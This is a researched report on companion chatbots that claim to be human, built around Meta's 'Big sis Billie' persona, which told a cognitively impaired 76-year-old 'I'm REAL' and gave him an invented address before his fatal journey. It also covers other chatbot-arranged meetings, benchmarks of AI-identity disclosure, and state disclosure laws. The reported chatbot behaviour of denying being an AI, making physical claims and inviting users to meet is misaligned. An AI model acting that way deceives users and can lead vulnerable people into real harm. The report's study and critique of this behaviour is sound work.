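# Companion chatbots that claim to be human, and the protection of cognitively impaired users

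## The death of Thongbue Wongbandue and the questions it raises

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers for friendship, romance or emotional support. Examples include Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, hosts thousands of chatbot characters on its platforms. These chatbots run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible next message. Someone sets the chatbot up to play a persona, which is a named character with a personality and often a picture. Part of this setup is usually in the system prompt, text that the company or developer gives the model before the user writes anything, to tell it how to behave. Users do not normally see this text.

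Some of these personas tell users that they are people and describe a body and a home, and a few offer to meet. Many users will read such messages as part of a game they have chosen to play, but a person whose memory or judgment is failing may find that harder. Cognitive impairment is a decline in memory, attention, reasoning or judgment from a person's earlier level, whether caused by a stroke or anything else. Doctors call it mild cognitive impairment when the decline is measurable but the person remains largely independent in everyday life, and dementia when it is severe enough to interfere with that independence.

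In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, died after setting out at night to visit a Meta chatbot persona called "Big sis Billie". *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, is the fullest account and draws on interviews with his family and the chat transcripts they provided.

### The conversation and the journey

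Wongbandue, whom friends called Bue, came to the United States from Thailand and washed dishes to pay for a degree in electrical engineering, then worked in kitchens for the rest of his career. He had a stroke on his 68th birthday, in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the concentration he needed to work as a chef, or even to cook at home. Apart from his wife and children, his social life was mostly on Facebook, where he stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda, a retired nurse, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. He died before the screening, which might have shown whether he had mild impairment or dementia, so the description of him as cognitively impaired rests on the stroke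 and his family's observations.

Meta created Big sis Billie itself, whereas users make most characters on its platforms from a template. In autumn 2023 the company launched "Billie", an advice-giving older sister with the face of the model Kendall Jenner, as one of 28 AI characters. It deleted the set within a year but kept a variant of Billie on Facebook Messenger, with a different woman's picture and the same opening line, in which she introduces herself as "your older sister and confidante". Meta left this variant up in January 2025, when it was removing other AI-run accounts. A spokeswoman described those accounts as part of "an early experiment", according to Fortune (2025).

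It is unclear how Bue came across the persona. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot answered it. His daughter Julie said every message after that was flirtatious and ended in heart emojis. The whole correspondence is about a thousand words long. Early on, Bue addressed Billie as his sister and said she should visit him in the United States, where he would show her a wonderful time. The chatbot replied that he was making it blush, and asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. In often garbled messages, he explained that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked her. He never asked for romantic role-play. When he wrote "I am not going to die before I meet you", the chatbot said it had feelings for him that were more than sisterly.

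This seems to have unsettled him, and he tried to slow things down, writing "let meet each other first, okay". The chatbot responded by asking whether it should make "a trip to Jersey THIS WEEKEND" to see him face to face. Bue suggested that he go to her instead. The chatbot replied that Billie was a 20-minute drive away and offered to leave the apartment door unlocked. Bue wrote that he was going to have a heart attack, and then asked several times whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the chatbot answered. When he asked where she lived, it gave him the address 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York City, with the door code BILLIE4U, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

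Short retellings of the case tend to lose the order of these messages. Bue was the first to mention a visit, loosely, and travelling to her was his idea. The chatbot gave him what he needed to act on it: a weekend, an address, a way to get in, and an assurance that someone would be there.

The screen carried two signs that Billie was software. A notice at the top of the conversation read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but the persona's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" also appeared under Billie's name in smaller type. Next to the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. The mark was accurate in the narrow sense that Meta had made Billie, but it wrongly suggested that she was a real woman. The conversation also sat at the top of Wongbandue's Messenger inbox, just above his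 chats with family and friends in Thailand. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that people have learned to treat direct messages as personal, so putting chatbots there makes them seem even more human.

On the morning of 25 March Bue began packing to see a friend in New York, where he had not lived for decades. He would not say who the friend was. Linda thought someone was luring him there to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to him, took him to the hardware store, had him chat with the neighbours, and finally hid his phone. Early in the evening his son called the police. They told Linda they could not stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, in his jacket. At 8:45 p.m. he set off for the station at a jog, pulling a roller bag.

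The family watched the tag move about two miles and stop by a Rutgers University parking lot in New Brunswick. Bue had fallen in the dark and injured his head and neck, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse after 15 minutes but later found that he was brain dead. He died on 28 March, after the family decided to end life support. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

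The family did not open Messenger and find Billie until the day after the fall. "Mom, it's an AI," Julie told her mother. They had spent a whole day arguing with him about robbers and strangers without knowing that there was no woman in New York, so none of them could tell him.

### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta declined to comment on the death, or to explain why it lets chatbots tell users that they are real people. An internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", gives a partial answer. It defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the company's chatbots. Horwitz described it further in a second article published the same day. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that article among the work that won the 2026 award for beat reporting. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff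 and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. According to the standards, acceptable outputs are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the document sets the outer limit of what a chatbot may do.

The standards permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to tell someone that healing quartz crystals are the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Horwitz found no restrictions on the two behaviors that mattered most in Bue's case, telling users that the chatbot is a real person and proposing to meet them in real life.

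Meta's rules did not explicitly permit chatbots to claim to be human, so it would overstate the evidence to say that Meta had decided its personas should do so. But the rules were detailed. They recommended a picture of Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish to deflect a request for a topless picture of her. They let a chatbot write a false story about the health of a living British royal only if it added that the story was untrue. Horwitz reports no comparable condition for a chatbot's false statements about itself.

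After being questioned in August 2025, Meta removed the passages on romantic role-play with children from its chatbot standards. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The company kept the provisions allowing false information and romantic role-play with adults. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* adds that an Instagram account for the same persona went offline after the incident. Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, but it had not released a new version of the standards when The Decoder reported that change. Without a published text, outsiders cannot check whether the rules for adults have also changed.

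The Big sis Billie persona was still behaving the same way four months after Bue's death, when a Reuters reporter chatted with it and other Meta characters. The characters proposed themselves as love interests unless he firmly rebuffed them, often suggested meeting in person without being prompted, and assured him that they were real. Billie invited him to Blu33, a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. In one respect that is worse than an invitation to a made-up apartment, because a user could go to the bar and wait there.

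Later that month the news agency tested Meta chatbots that imitated celebrities. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reports that the chatbots often insisted they were the actual actors and singers, and often invited the tester to meet them. One imitation of Swift, made by a Meta employee, suggested her home in Nashville and her tour bus as meeting places. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but Stone said such characters were acceptable if they carried a "parody" label, which some lacked. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the article was published. These journalists' tests don't show how often a typical user would meet such claims. But a reporter with no impairment got much the same replies as Bue, so it is hard to explain his transcript as a freak result of his garbled messages.

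Politicians responded quickly, though mostly on behalf of children. The day after the reports, Senator Josh Hawley announced in *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025) a Senate investigation into whether Meta's products enable exploitation, deception or other criminal harms to children. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX center objected to that emphasis, noting that the victim was an adult and that policymakers who concentrate on checking users' ages may leave vulnerable adults with little protection. He seems right about this case at least, since an age check would not have stopped a 76-year-old from talking to Billie.

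The official document that deals most directly with the death is a letter of 9 December 2025 from the Attorneys General (2025) of US states and territories to Meta and 12 other AI companies. Its list of harms begins with the death of "a 76-year-old New Jersey resident", and it quotes the "I'm REAL" message. It defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including any output that makes the software seem human. It demands warnings that stay permanently visible on the screen where the user types, whereas the notice above Bue's conversation did not stay visible. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the coalition wanted commitments by 16 January 2026. The letter warns that the companies may be breaking state laws on deceptive practices and defective products, but it makes no finding against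 Meta, and it cites Horwitz's article for the facts of Bue's death. Neither the letter nor the article mentions a lawsuit by the family.

### Human claims, physical claims and meeting invitations

Julie Wongbandue had two separate objections to the chatbot. She asked "Why did it have to lie?" about its assurance that Billie was real, and she said it was insane for a bot to say "Come visit me." The transcript also contains a third kind of statement that neither objection covers.

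| Kind of statement | What the persona asserts or offers | In Bue's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Human claim | That it is a person, or is not an AI | "I'm REAL", in reply to his repeated question |
| Physical claim | That it has a body, a location or a home | Blushing; sitting; a 20-minute drive away; an apartment with a door code |
| Meeting invitation | To meet in person, whether it proposes the meeting or accepts one | The trip to New Jersey; the unlocked door; the address, given on request |

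A chatbot's statement counts as a claim to be human if the person who asked would reasonably take it as one. Billie never wrote "I am a human being", but it told Bue that it was real when he was asking whether there was a woman he could visit. A lawyer for Meta could argue that the message asserted only that the chatbot existed, but in that context the only useful meaning of "real" was human.

Physical claims are much easier to overlook. "You're making me blush" is a stock phrase of flirtation, and on its own it would probably mislead few people. In this conversation, such phrases had already implied that Billie had a face that could redden before Bue asked anything. The later physical claims, a driving time and a door code, were information that a traveller needs and had no role in expressing affection.

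A rule against one kind of statement would not prevent the others. If Meta had only forbidden its personas to say they were human, the chatbot could still have dodged Bue's question with another line about blushing and sent him the address. With a ban only on invitations, Bue would still have believed that Billie was a woman living across the river, and he could have gone to look for her uninvited. The opposite of a human claim is an identity disclosure, a clear statement by the chatbot that it is an AI. The notice and small label in the interface identified Billie as an AI, but as far as Horwitz reports, Billie never told Bue this in the chat.

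### Other adults who set out for a meeting

At least two other adults have travelled to meetings that chatbots arranged. Both were using general-purpose assistants, not products sold as companions, and neither person's reason for going depended on believing the chatbot was human.

Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in southern California, used OpenAI's ChatGPT to work on scripts. Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, recounts how in spring 2025 the chatbot named itself Solara and told her about past lives she had shared with a soulmate. Small says that she did not prompt any role-play, and that the chatbot never backed down when she repeatedly asked whether what it told her was real. It told her the soulmate would be waiting on 27 April at a bench on the bluffs at Carpinteria. When she scouted the place beforehand and found no bench,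 the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She waited there until after sunset, but nobody came. Four weeks later she went to a Los Angeles bookstore for a second appointment, at 3:14 p.m., and again nobody came. The chatbot did not claim to be human, since Small expected to meet a human partner rather than the chatbot itself, but she responded to its invitation much as Wongbandue did to his.

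Most of what is public about the death of Jonathan Gavalas comes from allegations in his family's lawsuit against Google. According to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, the complaint says he had no mental health problems when he began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, travel planning and writing. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that after he started using the voice version, it took on a persona he had never requested and called him its husband. Fortune (2026) reports that he came to believe his "AI wife" was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and that in late September he drove there, armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The Miami Herald adds that the robot was to be the chatbot's physical body, and that the companies and locations Gemini named were all real. No truck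 came, and he died by suicide a few days later. Google expressed its sympathies and said it would keep improving its safeguards.

Gavalas thought he was in love with an AI, so he would have learned nothing new from an identity disclosure. By his family's account, he went to the airport because of a physical claim and an instruction to go somewhere. His case is the best reason to keep the three kinds of statement separate. It also shows that people can act on such messages without being cognitively impaired, since none of the accounts describes Small or Gavalas as impaired.

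### What remains unknown

Julie thinks Bue would have stayed at home if Billie had told him the truth. Without the words "I am real", she said, he would probably not have believed that someone was waiting in New York. The transcript gives her view some support, since he asked several times whether Billie was real and asked for the address only after she said she was. But the notice and the label already identified Billie as an AI, with no apparent effect, and on the day of the journey he overrode his wife, his daughter and the police. Because he had bouts of confusion, he might also have forgotten a truthful answer by the time he packed. Small's experience suggests that even a truthful answer may not be enough. When nobody came to the beach, ChatGPT dropped the Solara persona and admitted that the promise of a real-life meeting was "actually not true", but it resumed the persona almost at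 once, and she kept the second appointment. A truthful answer to Bue would very likely have lowered the chance of the journey, but one case cannot show by how much.

The link between the journey and the death is less direct than some summaries suggest. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an incident database entry whose summary is marked "AI generated", calls the death "a direct consequence" of the system's outputs. The chatbot gave Bue a reason to hurry to a station at night. He then fell, as he might have on the way to visit a human friend. One can hold Meta responsible for the deception without deciding how responsible it is for the accident.

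Horwitz does not report Billie's system prompt, so it is unclear whether any instruction encouraged the persona to say "I'm REAL" or whether the model produced the line because it suited the character. Without a clinical assessment, nobody can say how far Bue's impairment, rather than loneliness or hope, explains why he believed it.

The case raises two questions that can be considered without filling those gaps. The first is whether a companion chatbot should ever be allowed to say that it is human or that it can meet a user in person. The second is how it should change its behaviour when a user shows signs of cognitive impairment, as Bue did when he told Billie that he had had a stroke and was confused.

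## How a persona comes to say that it is human

Billie's system prompt is not public, but how chatbots generally come to give answers like "I'm REAL" is fairly well understood. If a company gives a language model a human character and no guidance on questions about its nature, the model will often say it is human, even if nobody told it to lie.

### Staying in character

A language model generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to each word that might come next given all the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Formally, the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next word given the n words before it. Those n words include the system prompt and every earlier message from the user and the chatbot.

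Developers first train the model to predict an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called pre-training. The collection includes novels, screenplays, interviews and forum arguments, so predicting it well means predicting what many kinds of people would say. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) therefore describes a chatbot as playing a role. The text at the start of the conversation describes a character, and the most likely continuation is what someone who fits that description would say next.

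The character can change during a conversation, because each new message joins the text that the model is continuing and can extend or override the short description at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre and note that a user can steer it into a different part without meaning to. Something like this may have happened with Billie. Meta had introduced her as an older sister, but after a few flirtatious messages the text looked like the opening of a love story, which human writing offers many ways to continue.

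Products sold to the public also go through a second stage, post-training, in which the developer uses example conversations and rewards to favour some kinds of answer over others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that a pre-trained model can play many characters and that post-training refines one of them, a helpful assistant. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is. In most products, the assistant has a strong habit of saying it is an AI.

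When a company gives such a model a human persona and a user asks whether it is real, the model can answer either way. The persona of a woman with a face, a sense of humour and an apartment makes "Yes" more likely, while post-training favours "I'm an AI". Unless the company has added a separate check, nothing else in the system verifies the answer. The outcome depends on how much of the text supports the persona, how firmly the developer trained the model to disclose that it is an AI, and how the user words the question. It also depends on chance, because the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities.

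*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a historical character changes what a model internally represents as true. The researchers asked models to play people such as Charles Darwin, and collected statements that the character would have believed but that are false today. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true or false. When only a system prompt assigned the character, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity every time the researchers checked, but its internal representation of what is true changed little.

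Training the character into the model had a stronger effect than prompting. When challenged, the model stood by the character's false beliefs in 14% of cases after ordinary training on in-character answers, and in 62% after a more thorough method that added a written description of the character's outlook and the character's reflections about itself. The study did not test claims to be human, so applying these results to companion chatbots is an inference. If it holds, a model that plays a woman because of its system prompt can still say that it is an AI, and the right instruction might get it to do so. A company that trains its characters into the model could find it harder to make them break character.

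### Where the addresses and invitations come from

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how a chatbot invents facts. A person who plays thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not have chosen one. It makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, and if the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

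Billie's apartment was probably an object of this kind. The chatbot had already told Bue that Billie was a 20-minute drive away, so when he asked where she lived, a consistent reply had to include an address, and the chatbot gave one. The model seems to have made up the door code, BILLIE4U, from the character's name. If Bue had been able to regenerate the message, he might well have received a different street.

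The persona's invitations to meet need no separate explanation, because characters who flirt and live near each other usually arrange to meet, in fiction as in life. Once Bue had mentioned a visit, agreeing continued the plot, while refusing would have required a reason that was not in the story. The Reuters reporter who later tested the persona received invitations without suggesting a meeting. This fits the same explanation, since a flirtatious opening is enough to make an invitation likely.

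Chatbots make physical claims even when nobody has given them a human persona. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a small vending business that told a customer it would deliver products "in person", wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same idea, says the offer was to bring snacks to Anthropic employees. Marks and colleagues also cite tests in which o3, an OpenAI model, reported running code on its own MacBook Pro. Their explanation is that even the assistant character draws on the humans in the training text, and the model sometimes plays it as a literal human. None of these conversations was romantic, so a company cannot expect to avoid physical claims just by making its personas non-romantic.

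Julie Wongbandue asked why the chatbot had to lie. Shanahan and colleagues would say that, strictly speaking, it did not. A person may say something false because they believe it, because they want to deceive, or because they tend to make things up. In their view, only the last applies literally to a chatbot, since a system that plays characters has no beliefs or intentions of its own. The probe results complicate this a little, because a model that produces a statement while internally representing it as false is closer to lying than their 2023 account allows. Still, representing a statement as false is different from wanting to mislead someone.

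For the protection of users little turns on this, because the user ends up with the same false belief either way.

Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play can affect the world, including through a user's actions, the difference between acting a part and acting in earnest starts to look "a little moot". The model's lack of intent is also no evidence about the company, which chose the character and could have checked what it told people.

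### What a simple persona does to disclosure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often models answer the identity question in character (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure by Design*). It put 20 wordings of the question to six text models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a model from the voice company Hume. Each wording was run ten times under each of 35 system prompts, making 7,000 cases per model. The prompts were of four kinds: a plain assistant, a simple persona, a persona ordered to stay in character, and a persona ordered not to disclose that it was an AI.

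As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AIs nearly 100% of the time, though Hume's did so much less often. With a simple persona, disclosure fell below 50% in most of the text models. The shortest of these personas gave little more than a name, an age and a sex, with no guidance on how to answer if asked about being an AI. Longer descriptions of about 200 words, covering hobbies and manner of speaking, lowered disclosure further, and the effect was largest for personas with no added instructions. The role-play account predicts this, since each extra line about a human character makes a claim to be human fit the character better. Instructions in a system prompt can also suppress disclosure almost completely.

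The researchers counted only an explicit statement of being an AI as disclosure. Some of the other answers were evasions, such as a remark that the question was "kinda deep", so a disclosure rate below 50% does not mean that most answers claimed to be human. GPT-4o graded the answers and disagreed with the human graders on only two of a sample of 200. The researchers also ran 42,000 spoken cases on each of two models. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while Hume's model showed no consistent pattern. All the tests were in English, and each consisted of a single question with no earlier conversation, so they simplify what a companion's user would experience.

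Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, found a similar drop with less direct questions. Diep assigned 16 openly available models the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician or a small business owner, and asked each one four questions about its knowledge and expertise, such as how it had acquired them. Across 19,200 answers, models without a professional persona mentioned being an AI at least 99.8% of the time, while models with one did so 36.2% of the time. One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

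Nobody in this audit asked the models whether they were AIs, so a model that did not disclose this had not denied it. The audit is more useful for showing how claims about a human life arise before a user thinks to ask. Disclosure also varied widely by character. The financial adviser disclosed in 60% of answers and the neurosurgeon in 24%, and the same model could differ by more than 50 percentage points between the two. Diep tested only one wording of each persona, so the profession may not be the cause. Either way, a company that has tested one of its characters knows little about how often the others will disclose.

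### How people ask, and what they hear back

Neither of those studies took its questions from ordinary users. Every question in *Disclosure by Design* mentioned an AI, a human, a machine or something similar, and real people are often less direct. The institute's next study, *RealityTest* (2026), began by showing 784 participants in 49 countries scenes from conversations in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin, and asking what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. This produced 3,152 responses, 1,956 written and 1,196 spoken.

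Only 31% of the responses asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Another 18% asked about the other party's life or background, 11% requested something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call, and about 3% tried a trick meant to expose a machine. The remaining 37% did not probe the question. In dating scenes, people asked directly less often and more often made requests like the video call, probably because a real match might take offence at the question. Asking a romantic companion is awkward in the same way, and more so the longer the relationship has lasted.

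The team then asked 17 text models the direct questions. Each model played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, and had no instructions about disclosure. The estimated disclosure rate ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 86% and its older GPT-4o 13%, while Google's models were all near the bottom. For six models that take spoken questions, the rate ranged from 10% to 57%. Of all the answers, 35% claimed outright to be human and 20% were ambiguous.

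The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Wording accounted for 26% of the variation in the text results and the model for 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time when asked with the least effective wordings. Only 51 of the 784 participants were 55 or older, and most used AI every day, so the study provides little evidence about the wordings that a confused 76-year-old like Bue would choose. Those wordings could change the answer more than switching to another company's model would.

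Asking again does not reliably help. The team put each case to each model five times. For the text models, all five answers agreed in 52% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A user who asks repeatedly, as Bue did, may get the truth once and a denial the next time. The effect of a long conversation was also hard to predict. After 20 messages, the same model disclosed that it was an AI much more often in some scenarios and much less often in others.

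Models disclosed that they were AI in 61% of cases when they played AI companions or therapists, one of the highest rates, but in only 17% when they played somebody on a dating app. The likely reason is that an AI companion is also an AI within the story, so the honest answer fits the character, whereas the dating character is supposed to be a person. Billie was a companion product, but as a flirtatious woman who lived across the river, she had more in common with the dating character. Many companion apps also use human personas, so the 61% is not a good estimate for companion apps in general.

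The newest models in *RealityTest* are from early 2026 and include Claude Opus 4.6 (66%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 30%). Neither institute study covers a model released in late 2026, so the percentages may not describe the chatbots people use now. The team has published its code and its written questions, so anyone with access to a newer model could repeat the test.

### Identity questions, role questions and "Are you real?"

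A chatbot that broke character at every personal question would be useless for fiction, so any rule must specify which questions require an honest answer. Gausen and colleagues separate a system's identity, which is a fact, from its role, which it can perform. A system cannot be both an AI and a human, so it must answer "Are you a human?" honestly. But an AI can play a girlfriend, and in their view it can say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" without contradicting its identity as an AI. Their full rules have more categories, four of which matter here.

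| Kind of question | Example from the rules | What the chatbot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity question | "Are you human?" | State clearly that it is an AI |
| Reality test | "Wait, just checking — you're still an AI, right?" | Leave the role and state that it is an AI |
| Role question | "Are you a woman?" | No disclosure needed |
| Question that implies a human life | "What was your childhood like?" | No disclosure needed |

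Bue asked "Are you real?", a question that appears neither in these rules nor among the 20 questions in the experiment. It does not fit the definition of an identity question well, because the rules limit that category to questions that need no inference, and "real" can mean several things. The question can mean "Are you a human being?", but a user in the middle of a fantasy story may be asking one character whether another is a ghost, and someone who has just received a declaration of love may want to know if the feeling is sincere. On a social network, the question can also mean "Is this a fake account?", and a check mark beside the name seems to answer that.

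The rules do offer a way to handle it. A role question becomes a reality test when the user is asking the chatbot to confirm reality. "Are you real?" is close to that description, although the examples all mention an AI or a bot. The user's plans for the answer can help settle which kind of question it is. In a fantasy story, nothing outside the conversation depends on the answer, but Bue was arranging a visit and needed to know whether there was somebody to visit.

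When the meaning of the question is unclear, wrongly staying in character can do much more harm than wrongly breaking character. A user who wanted the truth may act on a false "yes", while one who only wanted the next line of a story loses a moment of immersion and can carry on. A chatbot should therefore treat the question as a reality test by default, and as a role question only when the story leaves no doubt.

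Even with that addition, the rules would not have protected Bue. He believed that Billie was a woman, but "Are you a woman?" counts as a role question, which requires no disclosure. He also asked where she lived, and questions that imply a human life require no disclosure either. A persona could follow every rule in the table and still describe its apartment to anyone who had not first asked whether it was human. Gausen and colleagues present disclosure on request as a minimum and acknowledge that it cannot help people who never think to ask.

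### The claims that nobody has measured

No published test appears to score how often chatbots make physical claims or agree to meet. *RealityTest* comes close unintentionally, because some participants checked for an AI with invitations, such as asking the other party to come to their house. The check is sensible because software cannot turn up, but a chatbot that stays in character can accept, and the user will then take the acceptance as evidence of a human. Bue's message "let meet each other first, okay" may have been a check of this sort, and the chatbot replied by proposing a trip that weekend. The benchmark would record only whether such a reply disclosed that the speaker was an AI, so an acceptance and a refusal would get the same score if neither disclosed it.

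Research on companions has concentrated on how they talk about the relationship. *CompanionSim* (2026) uses simulated conversations to study companion-like behaviour, including claims about relationships. Participants rated the chatbots in these conversations as more natural than those in logs of real ones. The same approach could probably produce test conversations in which a user asks for an address or proposes a meeting. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence consists of transcripts and journalists' experiments, which show that chatbots claim to be human but not how often.

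### What developers could change

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the system prompt. In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon persona and added explicit permission to answer honestly about its true nature if asked. Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was only playing a role reduced it to 12.4%. That last result matters for companion companies, which might expect a model to be more candid when told that its character is fiction. The effect of the permission also varied between models. Disclosure rose by almost 90 percentage points in one model and fell slightly in another.

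Gausen and colleagues tested a stronger instruction on GPT-4o and Hume's model, which required the model always to disclose that it was an AI when asked. In text, the instruction helped when GPT-4o was a plain assistant but made no difference when it had a persona. The disclosure rate stayed below 25% when the rest of the prompt told the model not to disclose. Such an instruction is worth including, but a company would need to test it separately with each persona and each model.

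Training could make the habit of disclosure harder to override. A developer can reward honest answers to identity questions during post-training, or include the duty to disclose in a set of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The developer can also train the model on prompts designed to break the habit, so that it learns to keep disclosing even when it adopts a different name and style. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that such choices matter a lot. Size seems to matter much less, as Diep found only a weak link between a model's size and its disclosure rate.

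Each of these methods has a weakness, according to Gausen and colleagues. A model trained on rewards may learn to scatter "As an AI" through its answers, which would spoil role-play without making the model more honest when honesty matters. Written principles can conflict with one another or leave out a case, such as immersive role-play. Models trained against known attacks may still fail against new ones.

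A filter outside the model can detect identity questions and trigger a disclosure, or block an evasive answer before the user sees it. The company can update the filter quickly without retraining the model, but the filter has to recognise the question, and people word it in very many ways. A determined person can also disguise the request or remove the filter. Gausen and colleagues considered a fixed safe phrase that would always get a truthful answer, but decided against it, partly because inexperienced users would not know the phrase. It would have been little use to Bue, who would have had to learn it in advance and remember it.

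Many of these weaknesses involve people who want to deceive, such as a fraudster who strips the safeguards from an openly available model. They are less of an obstacle for a company like Meta, which controls the model, the persona and the app, and has no reason to bypass its own filter. Such a company faces a harder problem in recognising an unclear question like "Are you real?" and deciding in advance how to answer it.

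All these proposals deal with what a chatbot says when someone asks about its identity. A filter on outgoing messages could in principle also catch a persona that gives out a home address or agrees to a time and place to meet. It would have to distinguish an invitation to the user from a scene in a story the user and chatbot are writing together, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether it can.

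## Disclosure laws, and whether labels and reminders work

Most legislators have required companies to display a notice beside the conversation, and have not tried to change how a model answers. By September 2026 twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require some disclosure that the user is dealing with an AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). New Jersey, where Wongbandue lived, is not one of the twelve, and none of these laws was in force when he died.

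### Who must get a notice, and when

New York's law, in force since November 2025, is the simplest. The company that operates an AI companion must notify the user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires the notice to state that the user "is not communicating with a human". This applies to every user, whatever they already believe. The law covers only systems that retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, under the definition in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an archived copy of the bill. A company whose persona remembered nothing between sessions could argue that the law does not apply.

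California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator to give a "clear and conspicuous notification" only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it is human (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). The statute does not set a time for this notice or require the operator to repeat it to adults. The operator must remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required three-hourly reminders for all users if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, so the requirement for adults was removed before the bill passed.

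Maine's law covers any chatbot that a business uses in trade and commerce, not only companions. It took effect in September 2025, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires disclosure if the chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer", a condition similar to California's, but does not specify when the disclosure must be made. A breach violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. Consumers can also sue under that Act, but only if they lost money or property through a purchase, which would probably rule out users of free companions.

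Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also has a reasonableness condition, but it specifies the form of the notice more exactly. The operator can either keep a written notice on the screen throughout the interaction, or notify the user at the first interaction in any 24 hours and then every three hours (every hour if the user is under 18).

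Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design any AI system that deals directly with people so that they learn it is an AI, unless that is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not delay Article 50 (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*; Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

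| Law | Who must get the notice | When | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user of an AI companion | At the start, at most once a day; then every three hours of continuing use | Attorney General, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors in any case | No time set for adults; every three hours for known minors | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
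| Maine | Consumers, if a reasonable consumer may be misled | No time set | The state, and some purchasers |
| Connecticut SB 5 (from January 2027) | Users, if a reasonable individual would believe the chatbot human | Always visible; or at first use in 24 hours, then every three hours (hourly for minors) | Attorney General only |
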